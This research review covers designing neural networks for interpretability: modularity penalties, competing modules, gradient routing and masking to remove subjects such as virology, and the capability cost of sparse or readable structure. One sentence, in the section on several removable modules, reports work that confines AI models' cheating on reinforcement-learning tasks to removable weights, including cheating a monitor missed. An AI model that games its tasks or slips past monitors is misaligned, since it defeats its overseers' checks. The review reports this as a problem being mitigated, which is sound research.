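Noise in the neurons can have the same effect as wiring costs. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) describes a small network that learned four independent functions. Its connections formed four groups when the noise in each neuron grew with the neuron's activity, but not when the noise was constant. Like the formulas and grid tasks, this task had parts that the experimenters knew in advance. It is much less clear what the separate parts of predicting ordinary text would be.

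### Rewarding separation

A designer can also choose the groups of neurons first and penalise connections between them. Filan and colleagues had already made simple networks more clustered, with little loss of accuracy, by using a penalty or specially chosen starting weights. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, asked whether groups separated in this way would also take on different functions. They divided the neurons on each side of a weight matrix into four equal groups and rewarded the network for increasing

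C = (sum of squared weights within groups) / (sum of all squared weights)

If a matrix had one weight of 3 within a group and one weight of 1 between groups, C would be 9/10. With four groups, random weights give a C of about 0.25. A small transformer trained on modular addition reached a C of 1 in every penalised part and still solved the task completely.

The test for specialisation was to switch off one group of neurons at a time, and then all the groups except one. In an image classifier, one group was both necessary and sufficient for recognising trucks, but groups of neurons in an ordinary classifier were about as specialised. In a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model fine-tuned on chemistry questions, the groups hardly specialised by topic with or without the reward, and the version with the reward performed worse. For about 80% of examples in GPT-2, no single group was enough to make the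 right prediction.

The reward's one benefit was smaller circuits. When the researchers pruned the image classifiers to find the circuit for each class, the circuits in the ordinary network had 61% more parameters on average than those in the network trained with the reward. The penalised connections were less than 0.4% of the network, so their removal can't account for the difference.

One reason for the lack of specialisation may be that the groups were arbitrary and nothing in the reward connected them to tasks. The reward also applied to individual weight matrices, so later parts of the network could mix the groups' outputs again. Béna and Goodman found that structural separation guarantees specialised functions only when it is extreme.

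### Making modules compete

*Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (Rossigneux and Haroun, 2026) restricts which modules can be active, rather than restricting the weights. The main experiments divide a layer of 512 neurons in a small image classifier into four modules. For each image, the network keeps the module with the strongest overall activity and sets the others to zero. Unlike most mixture-of-experts models, it has no separate router.

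Two additional terms in the loss depend on entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is. The method turns the modules' activity into probabilities q₁ to q₄ and computes

entropy = −(q₁ ln q₁ + q₂ ln q₂ + q₃ ln q₃ + q₄ ln q₄)

The entropy of the four module probabilities is 0 if one module has all the probability and about 1.39 if the four are equal. The added loss is the average entropy for single images minus the entropy of the probabilities averaged over a batch. If one module has all the probability for each image and the modules are chosen equally often, the added loss is 0 − 1.39 = −1.39, the lowest possible value. If the same module has all the probability for every image, both entropies are 0, and if the four modules are equally probable for every image, both are 1.39. The added loss is 0 in either case. The loss therefore rewards choosing one module with confidence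 for each image and using all the modules equally across the batch, but neither term depends on what the images show.

On a set of photographs with 100 classes, this network was 57.8% accurate, compared with 58.8% for an ordinary one. Classes from the same broad category, such as dogs or vehicles, shared a module about three times as often as they would by chance. A version with a learned router did about as well with four modules, but with 16 its accuracy fell to 51.0%, compared with 56.8% for the version without a router.

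A control network was trained with the same two entropy terms but with all its modules left on. Its modules also came to favour different classes, but they depended on one another, and accuracy fell when only the favoured module stayed on. Specialisation alone therefore doesn't produce a module that works by itself, and each module must also be trained to work without the others.

Modules that had learned to work alone didn't necessarily work well together. In one run, switching on all four modules reduced accuracy from 58.1% to 53.5%. When two layers had such modules, switching them all on reduced accuracy from 59.4% to 36.2%.

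To test the boundaries, Rossigneux and Haroun assigned each class to the module it used most, then removed one module at a time. The table compares the average drops in accuracy, in percentage points, with those in an ordinary network divided into four fixed blocks.

| Network and layer | Drop on the module's own classes | Drop on other classes |
|---|---|---|
| Competing modules, second hidden layer | 22.4 | 11.4 |
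| Ordinary network, second hidden layer | 32.2 | 21.6 |
| Competing modules, third hidden layer | 27.3 | 9.2 |
| Ordinary network, third hidden layer | 19.9 | 13.1 |

In the second hidden layer, the gap between a module's own classes and the others is about 11 points in both networks. Competition clearly widened the gap only in the third layer. The damage to other classes presumably comes from images that use a different module from most of their class. In two larger image models, the method's accuracy was within about a point of ordinary training, but the researchers haven't yet tried it on language models.

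### Controlling where learning happens

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) lets a designer choose a function and assign it to particular weights, which none of the methods above allows. It changes the backward pass, the stage of training that computes how each weight should change. For chosen examples, it sets the signal that reaches some parts of the network to zero, so those parts still help to process the examples but don't learn from them.

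In a simple demonstration, a network compressed images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then rebuilt the images from those numbers. The researchers used images of the digits 0 to 4 to train only the first 16 numbers, and images of 5 to 9 to train only the last 16. They then trained a separate decoder to rebuild images of all ten digits from the last 16 numbers alone. It could rebuild 5 to 9, but produced nearly the same picture for every image of 0 to 4. This separation is notable because a network trained in the usual way on one set of digits can also encode the other set well.

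In language models, the researchers set aside some neurons for an unwanted subject and removed those neurons after training. In a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, the unwanted material was any story that mentioned forests or trees. In a 700-million-parameter model, they confined learning from 20 virology-related words, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of eight layers.

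The boundary in the larger model was not clean, because functions other than virology had also come to depend on the neurons. Removing them raised the loss by 1.69 on virology text and by 1.94 on general educational text. The researchers then repaired the model with 32 training steps on general text and tried to restore its virology knowledge with two examples. The loss was still 0.18 above its original level on virology but only 0.03 above it on general text, so the neurons did hold something specific to virology.

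Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version called selective gradient masking, which was less disruptive. It calculates all the gradients normally and only then discards the ones for weights that shouldn't learn. The earlier method blocked the signal on its way back through the network, which also altered the gradients for other weights. The new version treats three kinds of text differently:

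| Text | During prediction | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the unwanted subject | All weights are on | Only the reserved weights |
| Labelled as other subjects | The reserved weights are off | Only the ordinary weights |
| Unlabelled or uncertain | All weights are on | All weights |

The middle row prepares the model for the removal, since the ordinary weights have to practise working without the reserved ones.

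### Missing labels and the comparison with filtering

Because labels are unreliable in practice, a developer cannot simply leave the unwanted text out of the training data. Shilov and colleagues cite a classifier for hazardous biology that caught 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. With filtering, the model still learns from the unwanted text that the classifier misses, and it loses the harmless text that the classifier wrongly removes.

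Gradient masking can partly compensate for examples that the labelling missed. Suppose labelled Spanish text has already taught the reserved weights to predict Spanish. When the model meets an unlabelled Spanish sentence, those weights help to predict it, so there is less error for the other weights to correct. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption, which is unrelated to the problem of the same name in sparse autoencoders. Absorption didn't occur in a design where each text passed through only one of two separate modules, presumably because unlabelled text never reached the module trained on that kind of text.

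Shilov and colleagues measured the effect in a 64-million-parameter model trained on stories in English and Spanish. They reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 MLP neurons in each layer for Spanish. When 20% of the Spanish text was unlabelled, the training data included 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After the researchers removed the reserved weights, the model predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model trained on about 965,000 Spanish tokens, so by this measure less than 1% of the information had leaked. Leakage was higher in smaller models, down to 8 million parameters.

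When 1% of the Spanish text was unlabelled, the English half of the model only matched the English loss of a filtered model about 80% of the way through its training. But when the two were equally good at English, the English half was worse at Spanish than the filtered model.

The researchers then tried to remove biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, using Wikipedia's topic labels. They compared masking with two filters. The weak filter removed only biology articles, while the strict one also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. Masking left the model worse at biology than either filter did. The masked model did better on the neighbouring subjects than the strictly filtered model, but not as well as the weakly filtered one. Its loss on general subjects was slightly higher than an unfiltered model's, a difference equivalent to training with about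 5% less computation.

Retraining the models on biology further tested whether the knowledge was gone. The masked model and the strictly filtered model each needed 92 million biology tokens to catch up with the unfiltered model. A model trained in the ordinary way and then put through unlearning for biology needed only 13 million. But these experiments measured how well the models predicted text, not whether they could carry out a dangerous task.

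### Several removable modules

A developer may want to give virologists a model that knows virology and everyone else one that doesn't. Filtering the training data requires a separate training run for each combination of subjects. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) instead add a small module for each restricted subject to every MLP layer of a single model. Text on a restricted subject always trains that subject's module, but trains the shared part of the model only some of the time. This lets the shared part learn a little from the restricted text, but makes the boundary leakier.

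A model's score on a topic is the share of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same loss on that topic. In a 26-million-parameter model of children's stories with four removable topics, "Alien Encounters" scored 99% when its module was on. With only that module on, a topic about deadlines scored 61%, compared with 65% for a model trained without stories on that topic. Even perfect filtering leaves a high score, because other stories teach most of what is needed to predict these ones. The same pattern held whichever module was on. This amounts to a double dissociation between modules, which the experiments on single experts did not show.

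An 800-million-parameter model had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. When all the text had labels, removing modules worked about as well as filtering. When only half the text had labels, the removed subjects scored 60% with removing modules and 85% with filtering. The modules also worked together, even though training on labelled text never turned them all on at once. The image classifier's modules competed, and the difference may be that a shared core does most of this model's computation.

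Roland and colleagues tested models with up to 5 billion parameters, though they trained only one at each size from 2 billion upwards. Performance stayed close to that of filtered models at every size, and larger models lost more of the removed subject. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) used a related method at a later stage of training to confine cheating on tasks to removable weights, even when a monitor missed some kinds of cheating. Their models had up to 32 billion parameters.

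No choice of weights can fully separate subjects that depend on the same knowledge. Much of the knowledge needed to make a biological weapon is ordinary biology, so removing enough to be safe could make the model less useful to a doctor.

### What the boundary leaves unread

Gradient routing can also give a chosen meaning to a single unit. Cloud and colleagues trained a 303-million-parameter model so that, in most of its layers, learning to predict the word "California" could change only what the model wrote to the first number in the residual stream. Increasing that number after training made the model write about California. But the number also became associated with Oregon, Texas, Florida and Sacramento, which the researchers had not routed there. This kind of spread helps masking catch unlabelled text, but it makes the label on a single unit less precise.

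Most of these experiments reserve a whole block of weights, and the designer's label applies only to the block as a whole. In the Wikipedia model, 64 neurons and one attention head per layer had to hold most of what the model learned specifically from biology articles. Many of those neurons are probably polysemantic, because there are so few of them for so many topics. An engineer can delete such a block without understanding it. Cloud and colleagues also suggest monitoring when a block becomes active, which could warn a developer that the model is using its knowledge of biology. The developer would still have to interpret the neurons inside the block to find out what the model is doing with that knowledge.

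## How much capability does readable structure cost?

Giving every biological concept in the Wikipedia model its own neuron would take far more than 64 neurons per layer. At a given size, a network that gives each concept its own neuron can probably represent and compute less than one that doesn't. Readable structure can also make a network run more slowly, because chips run some kinds of network much faster than others, and it may require labels or extra training. A design can do almost as well as an ordinary network in one of these respects and much worse in another.

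### Computing with shared neurons

A network that stores features in superposition also has to compute new features from them. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) examines how many neurons this takes. In its main task, the network receives many yes-or-no features, at most two of which are present, and has to compute a list of ANDs. For example, the AND of "French" and "question" is 1 if the text is a question in French and 0 otherwise.

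They proved that the weights must hold on the order of M log M bits for a list of M pairs. If the network must make no errors, this bound follows from counting, because different lists need different settings of the weights, so there must be at least as many settings as lists. With a fixed number of square layers and a fixed number of bits per weight, each layer needs at least about √(M log M) neurons. They also constructed a network that uses about √M × log M neurons.

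Suppose there are 100,000 input features and the list has a million pairs. Each entry is one of about 5 billion possible pairs and takes 32.2 bits to specify, so the weights must hold about 32.2 million bits. A network with four square tables of 8-bit weights then needs at least 1,000 neurons per layer. Adler and Shavit don't state the constant in their construction, but if it is 1 and the logarithm is to base 2, they need about 20,000. With one neuron per AND, the layer would need a million, 50 to 1,000 times as many.

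The readable network needs hardly any more information, though. Each of its neurons can compute ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), so its weights only have to specify which two inputs it uses. That takes 33.2 bits per neuron, or 33.2 million bits in total, just above the minimum. Sharing neurons reduces the width needed for this task but barely shortens the description of what the network computes. However, an ordinary table of weights connecting 100,000 inputs to a million neurons has 100 billion entries, of which the readable network uses 2 million. The memory and computation it needs therefore depend on whether a computer can avoid storing and multiplying the other entries.

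The bound also applies only to an architecture that can compute any such list, given the right weights. Shi and colleagues point out that a much smaller network might be able to compute a particular list.

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, studied a case like this, in which the network always computes the AND of every pair of its m inputs. With one neuron per pair, it would need m(m − 1)/2 neurons. In their construction, each neuron reads a random subset of the inputs and becomes active if at least two of them are present. Averaging the neurons that read both inputs in a pair gives an estimate of their AND. Other inputs sometimes activate these neurons, but averaging keeps the error small when few inputs are present. Even if the inputs are already in superposition, the number of neurons grows roughly as the square root of m, ignoring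 logarithmic factors. (The paper's abstract gives a more cautious power of 2/3.) This is below Adler and Shavit's bound because the set of pairs never changes, so the weights don't have to encode which pairs to compute.

The logarithms matter in practice. When each input has its own dimension, the construction needs on the order of (log m)⁸/ε² neurons, where m is the number of inputs and ε is the permitted error. Shi and colleagues calculate that (log m)⁸ is about 25 billion for a million inputs. With an error of 0.1 and a constant factor of 1, the construction would need 2.5 trillion neurons, five times as many as using one per pair of inputs. Sharing neurons is certain to reduce the number needed only in extremely large networks, although better constructions may exist.

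A network could also combine a narrow residual stream with readable neurons. In *The Ball and the Box*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) worked out how wide a shared vector must be if a separate neuron reads each AND. For m features with k present, the width is between 2 and 16 times k log m when k is very small compared with m, depending on the neurons' thresholds and how strictly errors are counted. For a million features with ten present, their more detailed formulas give about 1,400 to 2,600 dimensions. Current language models have widths in this range, so superposition in the stream doesn't by itself rule out neurons with single meanings. But a million features form about 500 billion pairs, and a real network could have neurons for only a tiny fraction of them.

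Trained networks may not share neurons as efficiently as these constructions do. Shi and colleagues describe experiments in which a network with 50 neurons had to apply ReLU separately to each of 100 features. The network seemed to compute more functions than it had neurons, but later work traced this advantage to an accidental mixture of features in the target. Without that mixture, a network trained on squared error computed only half the functions. Training on the fourth power of the error, which penalises large errors more heavily, led each neuron to serve 10 to 12 features. So how much capacity a readable network gives up depends partly on whether ordinary training would have used that capacity.

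### Does superposition explain why wider models are better?

Language models improve steadily as they grow, a pattern known as a scaling law. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) argue in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* that superposition is an important cause. They used a version of Elhage and colleagues' toy model and controlled the amount of superposition with a term that either shrinks the weights or pushes each feature's vector towards length 1.

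With little superposition, the network stores the most common features and omits the rest, so its loss depends on how often the omitted features occur. Suppose there are 1,000 features, each with a frequency proportional to 1 divided by its rank. A layer that stores only the top 100 misses 31% of all occurrences, and one that stores the top 200 misses 21%. Doubling the width therefore reduces the loss by about 30%.

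With strong superposition, the network represents all the features, and the loss comes from their overlaps. The average squared overlap is about 1 divided by the width, so doubling the width halves the loss. This held for many distributions of feature frequency. At the same width, networks with more superposition had lower losses.

Liu and colleagues then fitted the losses of four families of open language models, with roughly 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The part of the loss that depends on model size was inversely proportional to the width raised to the power 0.91, close to the predicted 1. At that rate, doubling the width cuts this part of the loss by 47%. They suggest encouraging superposition so that smaller models can match larger ones, which is the opposite of what a designer of readable neurons wants.

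The match is suggestive, but other causes could produce the same exponent. A different toy model predicts the same relationship because parameters that do the same job average out one another's noise. The analysis of real models also treats each token as a feature and looks for superposition only in the output layer. Wider models usually have more layers too, and Liu and colleagues have to assume that the extra depth reduces the loss at a similar rate. Even if they are right, their result concerns networks of equal width, so it doesn't show that a narrow network with superposition would beat a much wider one with few active neurons and the same computing budget.

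### Why chips gain little from scattered zeros

In principle, a network with one nonzero weight in 1,000 needs only a thousandth of the multiplications. But graphics processors, which run most large models, can't realise most of this saving. They copy a block of numbers into fast memory and multiply the whole block at once. If the nonzero weights are scattered, nearly every block contains a few, so the chip still has to move and multiply the zeros around them.

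The alternative is to skip the zeros using the chip's general-purpose units. According to *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on its units for dense multiplication, but only about 60 trillion on its general-purpose units. With one nonzero weight in 1,000, skipping the zeros could be at most about 61 times faster than dense multiplication. The two methods should be equally fast when about 6% of the weights are nonzero, but the OpenAI researchers found an advantage to skipping only below 1%, presumably because finding scattered weights also takes time.

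Training benefits even less. The chip multiplies two dense tables to calculate how each weight should change, including weights that are currently zero. The optimiser, which decides the size of each step, also keeps running averages for every weight. The researchers had faster routines for parts of the process but hadn't built them into training, so better engineering could remove some of the overhead. They doubt that special chips could remove all of it, because wires that can connect any input to any output take up space that a dense design would use for arithmetic.

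Chips can exploit zeros more easily when they fall in a regular pattern. Some have a mode for tables of weights in which at least two of every four neighbours are zero. This can at most double the speed, and the OpenAI researchers usually gained less. It also leaves up to half the weights in place, far too many for circuits like theirs. A mixture of experts avoids the speed problem by skipping whole experts and multiplying the chosen ones as dense blocks, but an expert is much broader than a single concept. The researchers propose using sparse weights inside each expert.

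### How much existing density is redundant?

If ordinary models have many connections they don't need, removing them should reduce capability only slightly. The best evidence for this concerns attention. In *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2026) added an on-off gate to every connection between tokens in existing models. They then trained the models to close as many gates as possible while keeping the loss near a chosen limit, strengthening the penalty on open gates when the loss was below the limit and weakening it when the loss was above.

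| Model | Parameters | Connections kept | Loss before | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 0.22% | 3.48 | 3.501 |
| OLMo | 7 billion | 0.44% | 2.24 | 2.287 |

The models gave the correct next token about 2% and 5% less probability, respectively. On a text of 512 tokens, each attention head in OLMo kept roughly one or two connections per token. The resulting circuits were smaller in most tests. Before the change, for example, GPT-2 needed 61 attention heads to copy a letter from earlier in the text; afterwards, it needed nine. In one comparison, however, the sparse GPT-2 needed more heads to choose a number greater than an earlier one. Draye and colleagues suggest that it used different circuits for different examples.

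This is strong evidence that most attention connections are unnecessary on short texts. The models were trained on passages of only 64 and 512 tokens, and longer documents may need more connections. Ordinary attention gives every earlier token some weight, however small, so many of the removed connections may have contributed almost nothing. Each model also had about two weeks of further training (on eight processors for OLMo), during which it could reorganise its computation. The result covers only attention, not the MLPs.

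### Comparing the methods

| Method | Reported cost | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse weights | 100–1,000 times the computation for equal ability | Circuits about 16 times smaller |
| Sparse attention after training | Loss higher by 0.02–0.05 | 5–97 times fewer attention connections per circuit |
| Softmax linear units, with normalisation | No measured loss of performance | Interpretable neurons up from about 35% to 60%, but from 33% to 42% in the largest model |
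| Eight active neurons per layer | Layers eight times as wide for equal performance | Descriptions predict activity with 86.6% accuracy instead of 66.7% |
| Experts with separate outputs | Loss of 2.42 instead of 2.22 | Specificity of descriptions 0.52 instead of 0.27 |
| Steerling-8B's concept layer | Labels for over a trillion tokens and a small rise in loss | Named concepts with exact shares of each output |
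| Selective gradient masking | Equivalent to about 5% less training computation | One removable subject, with unread neurons inside |

The gains in the last column can't be ranked because circuit size and the clarity of individual neurons can vary independently. A small circuit can still contain polysemantic neurons, for example. The test for softmax linear units also covered only strong activations. The losses aren't comparable either, since the models differ in size and were trained on different text.

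Once someone has labelled a trillion tokens, later models could presumably reuse the labels, whereas a wide or sparse network is inefficient every time it runs. Sparse autoencoders and other explanations built separately from the model leave its ability intact, and their main drawback is approximation error.

### Is the cost unavoidable?

The argument that readable structure must reduce capability is strongest when the number of neurons is fixed. If a task has more useful features than the network has neurons, a network that gives each feature its own neuron has to leave some out. Wider networks with scattered connections can hold as much information, but the hardware argument is that they are still at a disadvantage because they run less efficiently.

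Some evidence suggests that the cost stays fixed or shrinks as models grow. Guide Labs found a gap in loss that didn't grow with model size. In the OpenAI experiments, widening a model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights made its predictions better and its circuits smaller, although the wider model takes more computation on current chips. Liu and colleagues observe that models beyond 70 billion parameters have grown mainly in depth, so a loss caused by limited width may matter less for the largest models.

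A constant gap in loss between a readable model and an ordinary one, however, can take proportionally more extra computation to close as the models grow. Suppose the part of the ordinary model's loss that depends on width is 0.4 and halves whenever the width doubles, and the readable model's loss is always 0.04 higher. The readable model can catch up by being 11% wider. Once the ordinary model's width-dependent loss has fallen to 0.08, the readable model must be twice as wide to match it, and at 0.04 no width is enough. If the readable model instead always needed twice the width, the gap in loss would shrink as both models grew.

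The penalty also depends on how readable the network has to be. Softmax linear units made more neurons interpretable with no measured penalty, but nobody has shown the same for a general language model in which nearly every neuron has one meaning and few connections. Weight-sparse training is the only method in the table that aims for both properties, and it has by far the largest penalty.
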